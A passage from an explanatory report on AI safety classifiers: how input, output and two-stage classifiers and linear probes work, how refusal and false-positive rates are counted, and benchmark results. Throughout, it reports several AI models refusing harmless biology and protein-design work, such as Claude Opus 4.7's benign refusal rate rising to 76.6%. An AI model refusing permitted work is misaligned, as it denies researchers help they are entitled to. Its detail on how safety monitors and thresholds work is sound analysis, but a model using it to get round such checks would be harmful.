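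Developers therefore set thresholds by testing them on realistic conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and chose the one that stopped the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, they accepted a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single questions and an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations. They accepted an increase of up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a test set with many harmless prompts that seem harmful. These limits were a choice, and stricter ones would have meant fewer wrongful blocks but more missed attacks.

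### The first version's refusal rates

The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Its designers had put robustness first. For an improved version, they expanded the allowed list, reset the thresholds and created more varied training examples. The improved method, applied to the same broad rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the attacks collected during testing of the prototype.

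The better-known figure of 0.38% comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. It is the increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers, so part of the fall from 1.74% reflects the narrower subject and the different way of counting. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

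Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% increase on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could have produced a difference of this size. This is only limited reassurance, because the true increase could also have been larger than 0.38%, and a random sample of chats contains few from chemists.

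### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

Cunningham and colleagues mostly compared classifiers by counting successful attacks, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They also recorded how much real traffic each complete system refused.

| System | Classifier computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
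| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things. The last column is based on very few events, since testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design and one in the final system. The refusal rates also include correct blocks.

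#### Judging the answer together with the request

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model had to check the whole answer. It was also associated with the largest fall in refusals, from 0.073% to 0.038%. A fall would be expected if output classifiers had been flagging harmless answers because they couldn't see the question. The comparison doesn't prove this was the cause, because the older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one guarded Claude Opus 4.

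#### A first stage that escalates

The two-stage design recovered the extra cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the average cost of such a system as

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the first and second classifiers and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first one passes on. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. If the small one costs 1 unit per exchange and the large one costs 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 units for running the large one on everything. The measured saving was greater, a factor of 5.4, because Cunningham and colleagues had also switched to a newer model and improved the engineering.

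Two stages can also reduce false positives, because a harmless exchange has to set off both classifiers before the system blocks it. Suppose the first flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second would flag 0.1% if it checked everything. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.01% of harmless exchanges would set off both. But classifiers trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage system sometimes performed slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, which they attributed to a weak first stage screening out would-be false positives. In production, though, the refusal rate fell only from 0.038% to 0.036%, and the second stage mainly saved money.

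#### Linear probes

Even a small first-stage classifier is a separate language model that has to process every exchange. The final version replaces it with a linear probe, which reuses calculations the guarded model has already made.

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token, a word or part of a word. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

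z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and z is the score. A positive score means the text looks harmful, and a negative score means it looks harmless. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the scores match the labels on the training examples.

Running a probe takes very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for a medium-sized, openly available model, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

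The probe produces a new score at every token, and a single high score can stop an answer, so a long harmless answer gives it thousands of chances to make a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average score across 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −1.25 and the answer continues. In use, a running average serves the same purpose.

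They also changed what the training penalises. Two answers about a chemical may begin with the same harmless introduction, but only one goes on to give restricted content. Ordinary training labels the whole of that answer harmful, including its introduction, which pushes the probe to score both answers as more harmful. The new method concentrates the penalty on the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then score the introduction as harmless, and training heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless answer.

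The researchers tested these changes by removing them one at a time and running each version of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. With every version set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe with neither change let the most attacks through. Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best. Averaging over far more or far fewer than 16 tokens made the results worse, as did using only some of the model's layers. The full probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

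The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though Cunningham and colleagues had set them to the same refusal rate on general conversations.

#### The combined score

In the final system, the probe checks everything and escalates suspicious exchanges to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

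Suppose the threshold is zero and a student's question gets +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The final score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, which is below the threshold, so the student gets an answer. Combining the scores helps because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and that the combination stopped more attacks than either method alone at the same refusal rate.

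But the probe's score still counts toward the final score when the second-stage classifier rates a request as harmless. If a virologist's question gets +3 from the probe and −2 from the classifier, the final score is +0.75 and the system blocks it. In the earlier two-stage design, the second classifier's result alone decided the outcome, so the question would have gone through. Given the probe's record on scientific requests, this could affect researchers more than other users.

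In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have blocked. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared some 99% of those queries. In all, the system would have blocked 0.05% of the traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for a model like Claude Opus 4.

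Anthropic also described the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison uses the 0.38% figure from 2025, which was the increase in refusals with a chemical-weapons classifier, measured on a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, and it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from there is about a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.036%. Adding the probe cut computation by a factor of eight but may have raised refusals a little. Anthropic chose the system with the probe, which was also apparently more robust.

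### What Google and OpenAI have published

Google also uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research on probes that check for requests for help with cyberattacks. In its two-stage design, a low probe score lets the request through, a high score blocks it immediately, and a score in between sends it to a language model for a decision. With about 8% of requests sent to the language model, this design made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

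This arrangement saves computing on the clearest cases, but a harmless request that gets a very high probe score never gets a second check. The upper threshold therefore matters a great deal to a security researcher whose work looks like an attack. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. When they chose thresholds, they gave the most weight to false alarms on requests unrelated to cybersecurity. That makes sense for a product that most people use for other things, but it protects defenders less.

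Because the first stage of OpenAI's biology system sorts only by topic, a biologist's false-positive rate there depends almost entirely on the second monitor.

OpenAI has also published gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies a written policy instead of learning from examples labelled in advance. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model, which would make it quicker to correct a rule that blocks too much. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run. The report recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks, and dual-use biology fits that description well.

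### Why harmless text still gets flagged

Harmful and harmless requests often use the same words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that a programmer who wants to "kill" a process only wants to stop a program. The classifier in that study wrongly flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection written to contain alarming words in safe contexts. The rate would be much lower on ordinary conversations, where such prompts are rare. Models also refuse harmless requests on their own, and *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) documents cases where small open-weight models did so because of a single word. Rewording a request to avoid this is harder in virology than in programming, because describing an experiment requires naming the virus.

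Encoded text causes false positives for a different reason. The instructions Sharma and colleagues published for their input classifier tell it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message contains, and any conversation too garbled to understand. The classifier is therefore meant to block even a harmless conversation in a home-made code. Programmers trigger the same rule by accident with the version identifiers mentioned earlier, hexadecimal numbers, and Base64, a common way of writing files such as images as plain text. Anthropic's help pages for Sonnet 4.5 also warn that long instructions with complicated conditions can look like an attempt to hide something. Anthropic advises users of its apps to explain what an encoded string is for. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for software developers, suggests considering whether the string is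 needed.

Explaining the string helps because the classifier has no other information about the project, although an attacker could write the same explanation. A classifier that checks an answer as it is generated also has to judge a paragraph before it is finished.

Long prompts, such as a researcher's question with several papers attached, can also cause false positives. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts became unreliable on long ones, and that one common design raised too many false alarms on them. Training on long documents would have helped but cost over ten times as much, so they redesigned the probe.

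Specialised subjects are even harder to classify correctly. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on two sets of chemistry exam questions. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26.05% on questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test. The rules were the same for both sets, and the researchers concluded that advanced technical content may exceed the classifier's ability to interpret it. The instruction to flag unintelligible text may make this worse, because a dense passage of organic chemistry can be nearly unintelligible to a small model.

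Real users' questions fell between the two. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude itself declined 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase the team had measured on general traffic.

Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives while catching the same share of attacks, so the problem should partly shrink as the underlying models improve. A two-stage system also makes a larger classifier practical, because the larger classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic. But developers have to measure errors on specialist questions to reduce them. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds on WildChat, where specialist science is rare, so a classifier can meet a 0.1% limit there while blocking a large share of chemists' questions.

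## Counting false positives from published rates

The meaning of a published block rate depends on what the developer counted and what it divided by, and Anthropic's figures differ in both. The figures below come from the two papers on constitutional classifiers, Anthropic's announcements about Fable, and its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Fable 5.1.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Out of what |
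|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (2025) | Extra refusals after adding chemical-weapons classifiers | 5,000 conversations |
| 0.05% (December 2025) | Requests that Sonnet 4.5's new classifiers would have blocked | All requests in a month |
| Under 5% (June 2026) | Sessions in which a Fable 5 classifier triggered | All sessions |
| 85% fewer (August 2026) | Biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 | Such fallbacks before the update |
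| 60% fewer (September 2026) | False positives in cybersecurity on Fable 5.1 | Such false positives before the update |
| 0.34% (September 2026) | Refusals by Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's app, with the production classifiers off | Harmless test prompts |

None of these figures is a classifier's false-positive rate, meaning the share of permitted requests that it blocks. The 0.34% looks most like one, but it measures only refusals by the model itself. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages, with the classifiers off. On the same test, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of prompts without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its app, even though its classifiers blocked almost every biology question at launch.

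### The launch figures for Fable 5

Published figures for Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, differ widely. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, shows the model's fallback rate reaching 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. The small test on seconds0.pages.dev found blocks on 43 of 120 exam questions (36%). jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, gives an estimate of about 0.03% of traffic for one safeguard.

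Anthropic's launch announcement has the figure to rely on for ordinary use. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and early data showed no fallback in more than 95%. The figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks by the classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

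The other numbers are consistent with this because they have different denominators. Half of the 120 exam questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine, and all 43 blocks fell on that half. Leaving out the mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security questions would raise the block rate from 36% to 72%. The 0.03% refers to a separate limit on AI development work. At launch, that limit applied without a fallback or a notice to the user, so a count of sessions with fallbacks wouldn't include it.

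### What an average means for one field

Suppose a service handles a million requests, 10,000 of them about biology, and its classifier blocks 500, or 0.05% of the total. If all 500 are about biology, the classifier blocks 5% of biology requests, a hundred times the overall rate. If all 500 are among 1,000 requests about virology, it blocks half of the virology requests.

The general formula is

rate in a field = overall rate × (field's share of blocks ÷ field's share of requests)

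In the biology example this gives 0.05% × (100% ÷ 1%) = 5%. An outsider who knows only the overall rate can't do the calculation, because it also needs the two shares.

Fable 5's limit on AI development affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, and according to jc-aiwiki, the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the limit affected 0.03 ÷ 0.1, or 30%, of what they sent. They may well be heavier users than average, which would lower that percentage, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

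The same reasoning applies to the "under 5%" figure. If 2% of Fable 5's sessions involved biology and a classifier triggered in every one of them, cybersecurity blocks could affect almost another 3% of sessions before the total reached 5%. Anthropic could then truthfully report a rate under 5% for a model that was nearly useless to biologists.

### From requests to sessions

A low rate per request can still interrupt many long sessions. If each request has a 0.5% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, a session of 40 requests has about an 18% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.995⁴⁰).

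The calculation also works in reverse, converting a rate per session into a rate per request. A rate of 5% of sessions equals 5% of requests if each session contains one request, about 0.5% if each contains 10, and about 0.13% if each contains 40. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the typical length of a session, so readers can't convert its figure into a rate per request or compare it directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

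Blocks in a real session aren't independent, however, because a blocked request can cause another block while it remains in the conversation. If 1,000 sessions have 40 requests each and 0.5% of requests are blocked, there are 200 blocks. They affect 200 sessions (20%) if each affected session has one block, but only 20 sessions (2%) if each has ten. The rate per request is the same in both cases, but in the second a few users are blocked repeatedly and the rest aren't blocked at all.

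Automatic switching makes counts of fallbacks harder to interpret. If a classifier blocks the fifth of 40 requests and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model answers that request and the 35 after it. A log of fallbacks may show one event, even though the user lost access to the stronger model for 36 requests. A developer that wants to measure the effect on users should also count the answers the weaker model gave after a mistaken block.

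### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because misuse is rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the harmless ones, or about 500. Of its 509 blocks, 98% are mistakes. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would leave about 50 wrongful blocks, and 85% of all blocks would still be mistakes. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one in 111,000 harmless requests.

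The blocking rule explained earlier can justify a classifier even if nearly all the users it blocks are innocent, provided the harm is large enough. But a 0.05% false-positive rate isn't enough on its own to justify blocking, since the classifier still turned away 500 people to stop nine harmful requests.

The example assumes that the rules restrict only harmful requests. Now suppose the developer extends them to cover 1,000 requests from honest researchers doing dual-use work, and that the classifier catches 900 of these. Its false-positive rate on everything else stays the same.

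| | Narrow rules | Broad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted requests per million | 10 | 1,010 |
| Correct blocks under the rules | 9 | 909 |
| False positives | 500 | 500 |
| Refusal rate | 0.051% | 0.141% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Share of blocks that are mistakes | 98% | 35% |

With the broad rules, the classifier blocks 1,400 honest users instead of 500. Only the refusal rate reflects this increase. The false-positive rate stays the same, and the share of blocks counted as mistakes falls by almost two-thirds.

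The refusal rate doesn't separate mistakes from intended blocks. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is the proportion of queries refused, so it includes any correctly refused requests for help with weapons. It is still an upper limit on the average false-positive rate, since wrongful blocks are only some of all blocks. The two rates are nearly equal when the rules are narrow and misuse is rare. This may be why Sharma and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 1.74% for their improved classifiers, although that figure was the share of traffic refused. Treating the two rates as the same could be badly misleading when the rules are as broad as Fable's.

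This may also explain a surprising claim in Anthropic's help page for Fable users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. As of September 2026, the page listed biology, distillation and frontier language model development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, though it gave no numbers. A virologist may be blocked all day, but Anthropic doesn't count many of those blocks as false positives because Fable's rules restrict a large fraction of virology, toxicology and drug design.

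The ranking also affects what users pay. When a request is blocked before any output, Anthropic charges for it in those three categories, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but not in other categories. A researcher can therefore be billed for an intended block. If the purpose is to avoid charging people for the company's mistakes, the relevant number is the share of blocks that are mistaken, which can be high even when the false-positive rate is low.

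### What an 85% cut leaves

The 85% reduction reported for August's biology update is relative. Fable 5 had about 15% as many biology-related fallbacks after the update as before, but Anthropic didn't publish how many there were in either period. If the old classifier blocked 10% of biology requests, the new one blocks 1.5%, but if the old one blocked 40%, the new one blocks 6%.

Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If "almost all" means 95%, and the company compared the two classifiers on the same requests, about 14% of biology requests would still have fallen back after the update. This is a rough guess and could be well off, because some of the original fallbacks happened on messages unrelated to biology, and users may ask more biology questions once they expect an answer.

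An 85% cut in fallbacks can also leave one group of users blocked as often as before. Suppose the launch classifier blocks 100 biology requests, 85 from students and patients and 15 from laboratories doing dual-use research. If the new classifier allows the first 85 but still blocks the other 15, fallbacks fall by 85% with no change for the laboratories. The real split is unknown, but Anthropic said it would keep blocking professional dual-use work.

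Press accounts kept the percentage but changed the unit. The Next Web reported the drop in fallbacks as a drop in "blocked questions", which is close, although one fallback can affect many questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described 85% fewer "interventions" on medical or biology questions.

Whether a figure counts false positives or all interventions matters more for cybersecurity. Anthropic announced 60% fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, while Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Suppose a user previously got ten blocks, five of them mistaken. Removing 60% of the mistaken blocks leaves two mistaken and five correct, so interventions fall by only 30%. The two figures agree only if nearly all the old blocks were mistaken, or if correct blocks fell at a similar rate.

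Part of the 60% came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now allows Fable to search source code for vulnerabilities, which it had restricted before. Blocks on that work were intended under the old rules and count as false positives only under the new ones. The rule change also benefits users, but it means the 60% doesn't measure how much the classifier improved at applying a fixed set of rules.

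### What zero errors prove

A test with no errors at all can still be consistent with a substantial error rate. If a classifier wrongly blocks a fraction r of permitted requests, the chance that it blocks none of n independent ones is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The usual upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true false positive rate were above the 95% upper bound, the chance of seeing no false positives in n harmless inputs would be less than 1 in 20. For large n, this bound is about 3/n.

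*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) applies this formula to a rule-based program that checks plans for editing the human genome and allows them, flags them for review or refuses them. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its false-positive rate. A rate above about 1% is therefore unlikely for plans like these, but the result doesn't establish that the rate is zero.

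That bound assumes the 288 plans are independent, but they came from only three templates. If a template's first plan passes, its close variants will probably pass too, so they add little evidence. Ali and colleagues therefore also calculated the bound with each template counted as one observation (n = 3), which raises it to 63.2%. The right bound is probably between the two, since variants add some evidence, but 1.03% is too optimistic to quote by itself. Both bounds also cover only refusals, and a researcher whose plan goes to a reviewer may lose days without being refused.

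A low false-positive rate has to be read alongside the share of dangerous material that the same system catches. In a separate test, Ali and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hazardous genetic cargo, the material that an edit would deliver. It caught 72% of harmless stand-ins for toxins (95% confidence interval 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged four of the 362 benign examples in the test set, a false-positive rate of 1.105%. But they didn't build this classifier into the program that passed the 288 plans, so the 72% detection rate and the absence of refusals of legitimate work come from different systems.

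Small tests of commercial models have the same limits. Fable 5 answered all 15 computer security questions in the June test, which is compatible with a true block rate as high as 18% on such questions. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, which makes a true block rate below about 82% unlikely. To show with the same confidence that a classifier blocks fewer than 0.05% of permitted biology requests, a tester would need to send about 6,000 independent requests and have none blocked.

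### The missing figures

An AI company with millions of users has plenty of requests to count, but it lacks a reliable judgement of which ones its rules permit. An outsider would need at least the figures below to evaluate Fable's trade-off in biology.

| What outsiders would need | The nearest figure from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Share of biology requests blocked, separately for teaching, medicine and each research field | "Almost all" biology queries at launch, then 85% fewer fallbacks |
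| Share of permitted biology requests blocked | A statement that the rate is among the company's lowest |
| Share of biology users who meet a block in a typical session or month | Under 5% of all sessions at Fable 5's launch, with no breakdown by field |
| Share of restricted biology requests caught at the same settings | A statement that the August classifier still generally triggers on them |
| The rules used to label requests | A list of restricted topics, such as virology and toxicology |

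The first two rows should cover the same period and the same set of requests, and be reported with the sample size and labelling method. The fourth row is essential because a developer can reduce false positives to zero by switching the classifier off.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Sharma and colleagues left out details of their method to protect the system, and exact rules or thresholds could help an attacker find gaps. The percentage of immunology questions that a classifier blocks by mistake seems much less useful to an attacker.

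Anthropic has published something similar for cybersecurity. For the Fable 5.1 system card, it sampled cyber-related traffic from two Opus models and used an AI grader to pick out purely defensive sessions. It then charted how often each model's classifiers blocked them. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The card also charts the share of harmful examples that the classifiers caught, so readers can compare both kinds of error, although the two charts use different sets of requests.

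The company has the data to do this for biology too. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. An AI grader could repeat the classifier's mistakes on difficult science, but experts could check a sample of the blocks. In the invented traffic under the broad rules above, they would find about 355 mistakes in 1,000 random blocks. Multiplying that share by the refusal rate of 0.141% gives a false-positive rate of 0.05%, because the rules permit nearly all requests. The experts would read 1,000 requests rather than a million.

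## Independent tests in biology, medicine and chemistry

Outside researchers can't see a developer's traffic or exact rules, but they can write their own questions, send them to many models and count the refusals. Their results provide some of the subject-level detail that developers leave out. However, the testers decide which questions are harmless, and the developer's rules may differ. "Refusal" below covers both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals unless the testers separated them.

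### The same task at three levels of risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, with little changed except the target protein. One task is to design a new protein that sticks tightly to a target. The benign version targets EGFR, a human protein that some cancer drugs block. The borderline version targets a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version targets a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers classified versions as benign, borderline or dual-use by fixed rules, using public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms.

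In May 2026, they sent the resulting 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had other AI models classify the answers. The refusal rates below include answers that deflect the question or change the task. Overall rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The paper also gives a range of 0.6% to 94.9%, apparently based on a slightly different definition.

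| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
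| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Whether the four Claude models in the test refused a request depended on the task as well as the organism named. When the target was a harmless human protein, they refused 10.1% of requests to predict its structure, 33.9% of requests to design a binder and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. For proteins from borderline organisms, they refused every request in seven of the eight task types but only 35% of requests to write analysis code.

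These differences matter to laboratories that use a model to run several steps in a row, because a refusal at any step can stop the work. Suppose a project needs one structure prediction, one binder design and one sequence design. The Claude models refused these tasks 10.1%, 33.9% and 48.3% of the time, respectively. If the refusals were independent, the project would get through all three steps about 31% of the time (0.899 × 0.661 × 0.517).

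### Youden's J

An overall refusal rate adds refusals of risky requests to refusals of harmless ones. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, subtracts one from the other:

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts, which they treated as the risky ones. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, even if it refuses everything or nothing. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score in the test, 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038.

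Kimi had the highest refusal rate of the models, and Grok had the seventh highest. Kimi refused work on human proteins almost as often as work on dangerous toxins, so ranking the models by refusal rate might misleadingly make it look like the safest.

Refusal rates can also be a poor measure of the remaining danger. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, sent 631 requests for toxin designs to 32 models and ran the answers through software that predicts whether a protein is plausible and toxic. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but about 24% of requests to each model produced a design that passed all the checks. When GPT-5.2 did answer, it produced plausible proteins more often than DeepSeek-V3. All the requests were for toxins, so the experiment does not measure these models' false-positive rates.

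A drawback of J is that it gives the two kinds of error equal weight. Under the blocking rule explained earlier, answering one dangerous request could do as much harm as a great many wrongful blocks. Grok failed to refuse 18.3% of the dual-use prompts, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused them all. A developer who thought those prompts were really dangerous could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 despite its lower J.

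### The fall in J for Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically on these prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign and two borderline. No prompt changed in the opposite direction. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, which cut J by 65%, from 0.667 to 0.234.

Weidener and colleagues call this a loss of calibration, not an improvement in safety. Their data clearly show that Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more often than Opus 4.6. The data are weaker evidence about safety, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on it. The researchers also didn't test disguised attacks, which a stricter filter might have stopped.

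*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 15 experts write 542 questions. In the team's view, a public model should refuse 398 of these and answer the other 144. Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the risky questions, compared with 94.1% for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.7 answered only 78.7% of the harmless ones, while most of the other heavily guarded Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. Opus 4.7 may therefore be slightly better at refusing risky questions, but the drop in harmless questions answered was much larger. The questions weren't disguised, so the results don't rule out a benefit against determined attackers.

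### When refusing legitimate research counts as success

The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench describe legitimate research. For instance, a protein that sticks to a staphylococcal toxin might neutralise it and become the starting point for an antidote. But a refusal to design such a protein counts as a success in J.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, includes a very similar task among its examples of routine research. The task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The same refusal could therefore raise a model's score in one test and count as hindering research in the other.

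A developer may have meant to restrict both tasks, and refusing them would then be an intended block. As Weidener and colleagues mainly use it, J therefore measures how well a model enforces broad restrictions. A developer that wanted to help people design antidotes would aim for a lower J on these prompts.

The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. Each was a request for practical help in making something more harmful, with no mention of a defensive or medical purpose. All four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 refused them every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96%, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused about 1%.

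Using these prompts as the risky ones changes the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J is 0.132 when refusing dual-use research counts as a success, but 0.960 − 0.038 = 0.922 when only openly harmful requests should be refused. That is well above the 0.677 of the best Claude model, though Grok still comes first with 0.970. However, fifteen prompts are too few for a precise ranking, and a real attacker would probably not state a harmful purpose so plainly.

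### How much depends on the questions

Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Refusing harmless biology was mainly a problem with Anthropic's most heavily guarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the smallest share of the harmless questions (76.3%) and refused the largest share of the risky ones (96.4%).

In biology, the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered in subjects that the experts had deliberately placed close to the boundary, such as general or well-known information about virology, biosafety and bioweapons. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

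Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of the harmless questions in BioTIER, although they refused 91.5% and 57.9%, respectively, of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. Part of the reason is probably that RefusalBench used requests for detailed design procedures, while many of BioTIER's harmless questions were short and conceptual. This doesn't fully explain Kimi's results, because Kimi also refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's risky questions. Kimi may be unusually likely to refuse protein design requests, or the service used to access it for RefusalBench may have added refusals.

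Claude's results vary just as widely. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 ordinary research tasks from the LAB-Bench benchmark, and it refused none of those held back for the final test. But it refused 21 of the 47 benign protein-design prompts from RefusalBench (44.7%). Weidener and colleagues had measured 32.9% for the same model on the same prompts, so the setup or date of a test can also change the result by more than ten percentage points.

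Wintermute and colleagues used tasks closer to real laboratory work. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. Most tasks came with data files. In one hazardous example, the user asks for help producing a protein that can be identified as a toxin only by analyzing the attached sequence. The researchers tested 16 combinations of ten models and software that let the models read files and use tools, and repeated every task three times.

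Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The design of the test made this outcome likely. The experts kept alarming words out of the hazardous tasks and hid the danger in the data, while many routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen", so a filter that relied mainly on vocabulary would do badly.

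The results are still useful, because attackers can choose their words too. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also tended to refuse many hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the same surface features triggered both kinds of refusal. Wintermute and colleagues describe the routine set as a way to measure how strict a model is, and leave it to developers to decide how strict it should be. LatchBio, a company that helped create the test, later reported that Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model it had tried.

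### Separating filters from models

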